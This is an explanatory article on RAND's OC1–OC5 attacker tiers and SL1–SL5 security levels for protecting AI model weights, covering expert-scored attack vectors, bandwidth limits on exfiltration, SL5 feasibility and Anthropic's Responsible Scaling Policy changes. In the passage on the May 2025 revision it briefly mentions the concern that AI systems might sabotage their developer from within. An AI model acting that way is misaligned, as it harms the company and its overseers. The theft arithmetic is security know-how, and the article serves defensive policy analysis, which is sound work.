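# RAND's attacker tiers (OC1–OC5) and security levels (SL1–SL5) for AI model weights

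## Who are the five kinds of attacker, and how did RAND rank them?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the non-profit research organisation RAND, introduced two matching scales for describing how well an AI developer can protect a model from theft. The operational capacity tiers (OC1 to OC5) rank attacking operations, from an amateur with a few free days up to the most important project of a major intelligence service. The security levels (SL1 to SL5) rank defences, and defences at each level would probably stop an attacker from the tier of the same number.

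By then several AI companies had published voluntary policies committing them to stronger security for more capable models. Policymakers had no common vocabulary for judging which attackers the promised measures would keep out, and Nevo and colleagues wanted to provide one with the scales.

### Why the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Whoever copies them gets the result of the developer's spending on computing power, data and research without paying for it. Nevo and colleagues cite reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. They estimate that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Besides the weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which it may be possible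 to work out from the weights. The developer then cannot restrict or monitor what the thief does with the model.

RAND focused on model weights, which are easier to guard than the architecture or training data. Many engineers need to know the architecture, and any of them could memorise it and leave. Training data often comes from public sources or commercial suppliers, so the developer doesn't have sole control of it. The weights of a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the best of its time, run to terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to spot or block. A company uses its weights constantly, but few of those uses require anyone to read them in full. The report leaves out attacks that corrupt a model or misuse it through its ordinary interface. It also leaves out models whose developers have already released the weights, since guarding one copy of a public file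 has no benefit.

Nevo and colleagues cite press reports that the weights of two models leaked, one from Meta and one from Mistral. They judge that in at least one case the developer permanently lost control of a model that was then among the world's best. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND therefore had to base its ranking of attackers on break-ins at other targets and on the opinions of specialists.

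### The five tiers

RAND defines each tier by comparison. An operation belongs to OC3, for instance, if it is "roughly less capable than or comparable to" ten experienced professionals with several months, $1 million and major attack infrastructure. Nevo and colleagues use these yardsticks:

| Tier and title | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure and prior access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
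| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with some limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None of either |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure; no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far less expertise | Several months | Up to $1 million (an insider has far less) | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has significant access |
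| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions, including human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades, plus the state resources of OC4 |

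The tiers' titles are only illustrations, and the definition takes precedence where the two conflict. The scale classifies operations, so the same people can appear in several tiers. An experienced hacker who attacks many targets at random counts as OC1, along with many hobbyists. A capable group that attacks a low-priority target counts as OC2, along with many individual professionals. The same group reaches OC3 when it commits months of work and substantial money to one victim.

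Many intelligence agencies and many leading state-sponsored groups routinely run OC4 operations. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can mount such operations more than 100 times a year. OC5 covers only the handful of operations that are the top priorities of the most capable states. A budget of $1 billion is plausible for these states. Nevo and colleagues note that the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020 alone.

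Each tier includes all the capacities of the tiers below it. This puts funding, expertise, numbers, infrastructure and prior access on a single scale, and RAND acknowledges that some information is lost as a result. The tiers are also unevenly spaced, with budgets growing tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. A state operation with $50 million to spend exceeds the OC4 budget but falls far short of the OC5 one. RAND treats the tiers as thresholds on a continuum and leaves readers to choose the one that best fits the threat they have in mind.

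OC3 is unusual because it groups crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations and industrial spies, who have money and skill but no inside access at the start, with disgruntled employees, who have much less of both but already have access. Nevo and colleagues group them because defending robustly against either requires a comparable investment, even though the specific measures only partly overlap. They rated each tier's ability to carry out an attack by the member best able to do it, so the OC3 ratings combine the skill of the best criminal hackers with the access of the best-placed insider. Few real attackers have both, unless a syndicate recruits an employee.

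### From interviews to scores

The ratings come mainly from interviews that Nevo and colleagues conducted with 32 experts: 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies (eight of them in information security), six national security specialists from government, six prominent figures from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats. From the interviews and published literature, the team compiled 38 attack vectors, each a distinct way to get closer to the weights. The team included a vector if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world, if a majority of the experts who commented thought it nascent but likely, or if several experts testified to real uses that remain secret.

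The vectors fall into nine categories. The scores below run from OC1 to OC5, for one example in each.

| Category | Vectors | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Intentional backdoors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
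| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | Less secure copies of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Model extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Services and equipment the organisation uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
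| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor and the wider security community do not yet know of or have not yet fixed. Social engineering means deceiving people into granting access. Side-channel attacks pick up secrets from physical traces, such as the signals equipment gives off. Model extraction reconstructs weights from a model's responses.

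A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. The experts first gave their own estimates, then commented on RAND's draft scores, and finally debated them in workshops.

These numbers are easy to overinterpret. Nevo and colleagues asked the experts to imagine an average technology company at SL1, the lowest security level, with only the protections that are available everywhere. (If a vector involved defeating a particular defence, they assumed that the company had it.) A leading AI company should be a harder target. An attack also only had to bring the attacker closer to the weights to count as a success. Finally, the estimates include willingness as well as ability. An armed break-in scores 2 at OC4 and 4 at OC5, presumably partly because OC5 attackers are more willing to take risks.

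The clearest gap in the scores is between criminals and states. The report's text lists eight attack vectors that are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but open to OC4 or OC5. The scores show nine, and the report's summary gives the number as about a dozen. Six of the nine involve buildings, hardware or people: slipping past physical access controls, penetrating protected hardware, armed break-ins, military takeover, getting a candidate hired at the company, and using leverage over the organisation. The other three are intentional backdoors, side channels and model extraction.

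### How much weight the scores can bear

RAND warns that each score covers a single operation, and that repeated attempts raise the odds that one succeeds. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of success. The chance that 20 independent attempts all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%.

Nevo and colleagues treated an attack vector as feasible for a tier only if it scored above 1, and used that cut-off to help decide which security level should contain the countermeasures. An attack with a 5% chance of success would score 1 and so count as infeasible. "Infeasible" can mean anything up to a one-in-five chance per attempt, which is not very reassuring when a patient attacker, or many attackers, can keep trying.

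The arithmetic overstates the attacker's chances in one way, because real attempts are seldom independent. A company that lacks the relevant flaw on the first attempt will probably still lack it on the twentieth, and a company that notices the first attempt may fix the weakness. A theft also usually takes several steps. If three independent steps each have a 70% chance of success, all three succeed only 34% of the time. RAND's scores therefore don't directly give the probability of losing the weights.

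The experts largely agreed about ordinary digital intrusion and about attackers in OC1 to OC3. They also came to agree that insiders are a significant source of risk. Their views varied widely on physical break-ins, supply chains and human intelligence, and especially on side channels and direct access to zero-days (unknown flaws) at scale. About AI-specific attacks, they agreed mainly that the uncertainty was large. Across all 38 attack vectors, they agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower tiers.

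Nevo and colleagues describe the scores as a conceptual centre of mass of opinion. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, and the team overrode opinions that documented cases contradicted. The scores can support a broad comparison, such as that crime syndicates can often bribe staff (4) while lone amateurs mostly cannot (1), but I would not rely on a difference of one point.

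 A 3 for side channels at OC5 may hide a split between experts who think such attacks routine and experts who think them exotic.

If the scores for state attackers are wrong, they are probably too low. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a ranking that relies on known cases will miss some. States also reuse their tools, so an additional operation costs them far less than the full cost of developing it would suggest. RAND also mostly assumed a foreign thief working in secret. A company would have a much harder time defending itself if its own government used state power against it.

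### Attackers who use AI

RAND's scores describe what was feasible in 2024. An asterisk marks seven attack vectors whose nature could change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and the five AI-specific attacks. Finding zero-days has no asterisk, but it is among the vectors whose feasibility has since changed.

RAND's later experiments show how fast AI is changing what unskilled attackers can do. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run between September 2025 and January 2026, in which half of the 157 participants had AI chatbots to help with a set of hacking exercises. The chatbots mostly made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody finished the harder exercises with or without them. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen,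 Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes giving the same exercises to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models write and run programs by themselves, using models available to the public in April 2026. It solved every exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, on prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. By comparison, OC1 allows several days and $1,000. However, the exercises had no active defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues note that AI may be strengthening defence too.

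Evidence from real attacks supports this. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a single French-speaking hacktivist used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks, broke into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw, and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform. In another, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted roughly fifty organisations, and one of its automated workflows found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. In 2024, RAND scored OC2 attackers 2 for finding individual zero-days and 1 for access to them at scale.

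Anthropic concludes that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state operations and individuals, and that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable guide to who is behind it. The company chose these cases because they were notable, and says they are not typical. The student group also collected material in line with state intelligence priorities, so its members may not have been amateurs. Still, the hacktivist case by itself is hard to reconcile with placing individual attackers in OC1 or OC2.

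The tiers, though set by headcount and budget, still hold as definitions because RAND defined them by comparison. A lone attacker whose AI agents match ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million is running an operation comparable to OC3. But defenders can no longer infer the tier from the type of person attacking. A company that plans for OC2 because it expects only lone hackers may now be planning for the wrong tier, and the 2024 scores for the lower tiers are probably too low wherever the work is digital.

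The top of the scale looks sturdier, because most of the vectors that RAND reserves for states need something software can't provide, such as legal cover, a tap on a telephone network or a team that can enter a building. AI agents could still remove one obstacle. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) lists the difficulty of assembling expert-level capacity among the things that have held back sophisticated attacks at scale, and agents could reduce that difficulty. Anthropic's report describes a criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says every route failed, though it is describing its own defences.

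If AI raises attackers' skill and leaves their other capabilities unchanged, a single ranking describes them less accurately than it did in 2024. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes six separate ratings: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Zhang designed them for a different problem, the misuse of models whose weights are public, but they would let an analyst record a hacktivist with expert skills and no organisation. However, six ratings do not correspond directly to five security levels.

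RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the 2024 definitions of OC1 to OC5 unchanged. It extends the framework from weights to the techniques and know-how behind AI models, with 44 attack vectors and a parallel set of five security levels. Its expert workshop took place in May 2025, almost a year before the AI agents that Sperisen and colleagues tested.

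## What does each security level require, and can the highest be built?

RAND defines each security level by the attacker it should stop. To show companies what to do, it also drew up a benchmark for each level, which lists the minimum measures it estimates a company needs. RAND stresses that the benchmarks are guidance, not a complete standard or a compliance regime.

The definition of SL5 is weaker than those of the lower levels. Systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" attackers in the matching tier (at SL2 and SL4, only most of their operations), while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. A company could meet the SL5 definition even if its security staff doubted that the system would survive a determined attack by a major state.

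### How RAND filled the benchmarks

RAND placed each measure at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack vector the measure blocks. Bribery becomes feasible at OC3, so insider threat programmes start at SL3. Side-channel attacks become feasible at OC4, so protection against them starts at SL4.

Experts then adjusted the lists over several rounds, considering how the measures interact and how much redundancy a system needs in case some fail. RAND followed no strict formula here, so nobody could rebuild the benchmarks from the scores alone.

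Each benchmark includes everything in the ones below it. Strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another, since a company with excellent software can still lose its model through a bribed engineer or a forgotten copy. Some of the requirements have numbers attached, which show how steeply the demands rise:

| Level | Deadline for security updates | Security staff | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
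| SL1 | Two weeks, or a month in difficult cases | One person may be enough | No requirement |
| SL2 | 7 days on personal devices, 21 on production systems | A qualified team on call at all hours | No requirement |
| SL3 | For critical updates, 2 days on personal devices and 7 on production systems | At least 24 people or 5% of headcount, whichever is larger | Two |
| SL4 | As SL3 | About 100, at least ten of them with hands-on experience of state-level attackers | Four |
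| SL5 | As SL3 | As SL4, plus a dedicated team searching for zero-days | Eight |

A layer is independent if the security team believes it would hold even if an attacker defeated all the others. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, RAND considers the whole system to have failed.

### What marks each step

SL1 requires ordinary good security practice. The company keeps its weights mainly with a standard cloud provider, encrypts them, restricts access to the staff who need it and logs who opens them. RAND advises companies at this level to buy existing security products, because products built in-house are more likely to introduce flaws than fix them. RAND considers SL1 sufficient against only the most trivial attackers.

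At SL2, the weights must be kept only on servers, not laptops. Every sensitive interaction is recorded in a log that nobody can edit, and an outside firm tries to break in before the system counts as secure. RAND calls it critical to centralise the weights on a few monitored systems, although its detailed list still allows untracked copies on the internal network if they meet the same requirements. The SL2 threat model excludes insiders, even though RAND ranks them among the biggest risks at this level. RAND notes in its 2026 work on algorithmic insights that the lower levels are close to industry best practice, which most frontier developers may already follow.

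SL3 changes how researchers work, because even authorised staff can no longer read the weights directly. RAND gives three alternatives:

- Staff use only functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. A function that returns one weight at a time looks harmless, but a thief can call it over and over until the copy is complete.
- Staff run any code they like on a machine that can send out very little data.
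- Staff work freely in a sealed room, on computers with no outside connections, and carry no electronic devices in or out.

Much existing software for debugging models and studying their inner workings fails all three tests because it needs full access to the weights. SL3 also requires background checks for all employees, screening every six months for those with sensitive access, and two people's approval for any change to sensitive code.

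At SL4 the company stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. Physical components, such as low-bandwidth cables, limit how fast data can leave. The benchmark also calls for confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data encrypted or isolated during processing so that even the machine's operator can't read it. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, says such hardware can also prove cryptographically which code it is running. The company also has to change its priorities, by letting the security team veto product decisions and by vetting investors in case one uses its influence to weaken security.

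SL5 requires the weights to stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, or inside a tamper-proof device that can run and fine-tune the model but can't output its weights. No more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network, and several people must review each transfer. Protection must match what the US government requires for Top Secret intelligence. Armed guards watch the site, nobody works on the system alone, and senior officials get personal protection. If the service breaks down, engineers may not plug in an outside device to repair it, even if customers have to wait.

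### Do output limits work?

Output limits slow theft by restricting how much data can leave a data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave, a thief can't have taken more than 10 gigabytes by any method. At 1 megabyte per second, copying out a model whose weights fill one terabyte (a million megabytes) would take about 11.6 days. At 10 kilobytes per second it would take about three years, and by then the model would probably be out of date.

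However, a thief doesn't need an exact copy. Models still perform decently with only 4 bits per weight, and RAND advises companies to set their limits on that assumption. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work by Brown and Mazieka, who found that about 1 bit per weight is probably feasible if the thief can retrain the model afterwards. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, the times shrink as follows:

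| Copy | Size | At 1 MB per second | At 10 KB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per weight | 1 TB | 11.6 days | 3.2 years |
| 4 bits per weight | 250 GB | 2.9 days | 9.5 months |
| 1 bit per weight | 62.5 GB | 17 hours | 72 days |

RAND's suggested limit for SL4 is stricter than either of these rates. It allows data equal to about 5% of the weights' size to leave per year, which for a one-terabyte model is roughly 1.6 kilobytes per second. At that rate, even the 1-bit copy would take 15 months.

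The SL3 figures are less consistent. RAND suggests limiting total output to under 1% of the weights per year, but also allowing each approved researcher 1 gigabyte a month, across perhaps 50 accounts. Together, those accounts could remove 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of a one-terabyte model. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to take the full copy and about five to take the 1-bit version. The quotas therefore protect well against a lone insider but poorly against an attacker who takes over all the accounts.

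RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them incredibly useful, with little effect on legitimate use. Others thought them ineffective, and impossible to apply without severely harming legitimate use. Part of this dispute depends on what the model is for. At about four bytes of text per token, the SL4 limit allows around 400 tokens per second for all users of a site combined. That may be enough for a small research group, but a public chatbot with millions of users needs far more. A limit loose enough for a service to send out 1 megabyte of text per second would also let an attacker steal the full weights in under two weeks.

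*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests easing the conflict by compressing a model's answers, since text compresses much better than weights do, and tightening the limit on outgoing data accordingly. The most capable model would send only a few bits at a time to a weaker model outside, which would write out the full reply. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers an attacker who fully controls the server that runs the model. The attacker's main advantage is that users expect to make an enormous number of calls each day, so there is plenty of traffic in which to hide stolen data. The analysis excludes attackers who steal the hardware or send the weights out through an employee's laptop, and a limit on the server's connection wouldn't stop them.

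Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth, which the company introduced in May 2025 among more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. RAND warns that bandwidth limits may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about the details of SL3, with some wanting it slightly stricter and others slightly looser. They disagreed more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Opinions ranged from the view that the SL3 benchmark was enough to stop every attacker to the view that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation.

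Neither extreme fits the rest of RAND's evidence well. SL3 could be enough against everyone only if the attack vectors reserved to states mattered very little, because the SL3 benchmark does almost nothing about some of them, such as side channels. The pessimists can point to organisations that RAND says suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security, including US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme. These cases show that strong defences can fail, but the defences may still have stopped or delayed some attackers.

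The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure without a sharp cut, for example to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's SL3 benchmark sets a different cap for each type of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code under an output limit, 50 may work with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. Separate caps seem more sensible than a single number, because a hundred people who can each remove a gigabyte a month are less dangerous than five who can copy the whole file.

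The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those likely to damage productivity, collaboration and company culture. Popular machine-learning software would probably fail an SL4 review because it depends on so much outside code, so a company would have to secure it at great effort or write its own. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, an industry group trying to make SL5 achievable. In a talk to AI researchers (Thiergart 2025, *Security*), she argued that dividing information into compartments at SL5, as US intelligence agencies do, would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. She also said that government clearances take too long, many key engineers aren't US citizens, and few of them want to move to a remote data centre in the desert.

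### Can anyone build SL5?

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It believed that off-the-shelf products and standard industry principles could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. RAND had left out measures that needed novel research, but several of those it included still had to be developed. It knew of no existing version of the tamper-proof device for running models, and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies.

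In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo, who led the RAND report, proposed a US government programme to close the gap in two to three years. Nevo argued that the market wouldn't close it, because AI companies bear only part of the harm that a compromised model could cause, and a company that invests heavily in security may fall behind competitors that don't. The programme would cover software, hardware, personnel, facilities and shared operations, including quarterly attack exercises led by US intelligence and military agencies. The government would first build small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The goal was to have SL5 ready in case it became necessary, without obliging companies to adopt it immediately.

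The SL5 Task Force has the same goal and wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, warns that on the default path AI will probably automate AI research before SL5 exists. In March 2026 the group published the first draft of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It adapts 43 controls in 10 families from the US government's main catalogue of security controls, and aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and designing chips, so meeting all 43 controls would not be enough to reach SL5.

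In the draft, the company works on a private network with no outside connections. The most sensitive models are kept in "weight enclaves" on that network, each of which must fit inside a single facility. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and hardware limits how much data can leave. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues had in mind a company close to automating its own AI research, which would get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access. Their design therefore avoids the problem of serving the public at SL5.

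Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether private background checks can be good enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in training data, or whether chips with the necessary protections will arrive in time. In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing as the next step, though it wasn't yet ready for production use with AI chips. VentureBeat reports a later survey by an industry consortium and the research firm IDC, in which 18% of organisations were using confidential computing in production and 57% were piloting it. But the survey covers organisations in general, and SL5 requires stronger protection than an ordinary business needs. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation still depends on a separate processor, and commercial designs don't aim to resist physical attack. Chipmakers have to add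 missing protections before they finalise a design, so a company that asks late may wait years.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) is more optimistic. It sets out a design for SL5 sites that only run finished models, and concludes that developers can build them today with proven technologies. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes (devices that let data flow in only one direction) and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as specified. The sites would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also calls for detailed design work and prototypes, so the claim still has to be confirmed by construction and testing.

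This reverses the 2024 conclusion for one narrow use. A finished model is easier to isolate than one in training because its weights no longer change. Operators can load them once, freeze the software and let only small amounts of predictable data in and out. During training, researchers constantly revise code and bring in outside data, either of which could carry an attack. A training site also holds more worth stealing, since the weights, training data and proprietary algorithms are all there together. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes this concentration of value as unprecedented.

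Training across several sites is harder still, because the sites must exchange gradients, the calculated adjustments to the weights. Gradients include one number for every weight, so without compression they are about as large as the model itself. A connection that can send them in ten hours can send a stolen model in about the same time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a ten-hour delay may be enough to discourage distributed training but clearly does not protect against theft. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies might carry gradients between sites once a day on physical media, though they call the idea speculative.

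In 2024 RAND expected training to take place on a fully isolated network and thought that serving models to customers needed more research. The 2026 design doesn't solve the problem of serving a mass-market chatbot, which needs far more connectivity than these sites allow. The design also protects a model only once it arrives at a site. Nevo suggests that pilot sites could serve as emergency shelters for models found after training to need SL5 protection, but a state could already have copied the weights during training.

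## How have AI companies and governments used the levels?

RAND described five levels of protection but left others to decide which models need which level. Anthropic has done this in the most detail. In September 2023, before RAND's report came out, it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2026) later described the policy as based on if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, the company had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL).

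### How ASL-3 compares with SL3

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, required the company to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard before deploying a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

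ASL-3 and SL3 share a number and aim at similar attackers, but Anthropic never promised to reach SL3. It named RAND's report as one of eight pieces of guidance to follow "where appropriate". The two differ as follows:

| | ASL-3 Security Standard (version 2.2) | RAND's SL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies | Covers all but about ten groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from zero-days | Covers operations up to OC3 |
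| States | Covers only broad, untargeted techniques | Doesn't cover OC4 operations |
| Employees | Covers only those who can't get access to systems that process the weights | Covers insiders with significant access |
| Security staff | Roughly 5–10% of employees, including related roles | At least 24 people or 5% of headcount, whichever is larger |
| Independent layers | No number | Two |

The two are close in how well they protect against outsiders. ASL-3's exception for about ten groups is narrow, because a group without state-level resources stays in scope no matter how many zero-days it has. This limit matters more now than it did when Anthropic wrote the standard, because AI has since helped small groups search for zero-days, and ASL-3 has to protect against those groups too.

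The large difference concerns insiders, and on this point ASL-3 once came much closer to SL3 than it does in the table.

### The change of May 2025

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 31 March 2025, listed employees among the attackers ASL-3 had to stop. A footnote made one exception, for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but Anthropic promised controls against most other insider risk.

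On 14 May Anthropic rewrote the footnote to promise controls only against "basic insider risk", meaning risk from people without persistent or temporary access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic classed anyone who had such access, or could request it, as a "sophisticated" insider and excluded them from the promise. Eight days later, it activated ASL-3 for its new model, Claude Opus 4.

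Anthropic called the change "a minor revision", but it clearly narrowed the requirement's scope by excluding the employees best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic made the change shortly before it had to meet the requirement, though that doesn't show it would have failed the old one.

Anthropic gave two reasons in the changelog. A weapons disaster of the kind ASL-3 addresses would require many people to have an unguarded model, which is more likely to come from a universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards) than from theft. Few employees could steal the weights anyway, so including them changes the risk little. For the other capability that triggered ASL-3 security, full automation of an entry-level researcher's work, Anthropic worried mainly about AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require theft.

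The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable as a claim about likelihood. The argument from the small number of employees is weaker, because one thief who posts the weights online gives everyone a copy without safeguards. Unlike a jailbreak, which Anthropic could fix, published weights couldn't be recalled.

Anthropic's actual defences against these insiders may exceed what its policy required under the narrower footnote. In non-binding plans from October 2024, the company intended to replace standing high-privilege access to the weights with temporary access, which staff would get only after giving a justification, using a hardware key and obtaining a colleague's approval. It also planned to use fake model weights as bait for intruders.

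### From commitment to recommendation

Version 2.1 also required that any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress have at least ASL-4 security, which would protect its weights from state-level attackers. If Anthropic failed to meet a required standard, it might have to stop training more capable models and, as a last resort, delete the weights. Anthropic never said in detail what ASL-4 would involve.

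In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, the company separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For security, the split now looks like this:

| Capability of the model | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
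| Replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | Apply ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use | Security roughly at SL4, depending on the likely attackers |
| Automates or dramatically accelerates AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats | Security roughly at SL4, and controls that bind even the chief executive |

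The last row reverses the May 2025 position on insiders, but only as a recommendation. Anthropic thinks developers of such models should be able to argue that even malicious employees with the most access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic's main reason for the split is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also found its capability thresholds more ambiguous than expected, which weakened its case to other companies and governments. And it doubted that a single company could meet the higher standards, citing as an example RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was out of reach and would probably need government help.

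RAND's judgement in that illustration was about SL5, but the minimum standard Anthropic had promised was ASL-4, whose nearest equivalent is SL4. RAND never called SL4 impossible. The difficulty of SL5 was relevant because Anthropic had warned that its most capable models might need more than ASL-4, but it doesn't explain why SL4 became a recommendation. Most of the justification for that change has to come from the argument about competitors.

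In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic weakened its future security commitments but kept its existing protections. They worry that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Other companies modelled their frameworks on the RSP and may now lower their own commitments without adding any of its new transparency measures. Williams and Freund also argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

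They also point out that the old commitment was weaker than many readers believed. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to pass one, without equivalent protection. Still, Anthropic used to start from strong requirements and could argue for lowering them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if its competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

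Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the new version but came to see it more favourably. They think a company should admit its constraints instead of maintaining promises it wouldn't keep. That is a good argument for candour, but admitting constraints doesn't make the weights safer. A promise that was hard to break gave Anthropic's security staff a stronger claim on money and researchers' time than a recommendation does.

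### Anthropic reaches the SL4 threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, still includes SL4 in its recommendations for the industry. It now uses the AI Safety Level (ASL) terms only to name existing protections. For future models, Anthropic now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make, because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid.

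Anthropic has also changed the capabilities that trigger the recommendation. In February, the threshold for new biological weapons covered models that could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Since May, a model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists to meet it. In July, Anthropic clarified that steady overall progress would not meet the threshold for automated research, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It said these changes better capture the dangers it has in mind. Such changes can also make a security level apply earlier or later, even when the level itself stays the same.

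*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's models may plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July.

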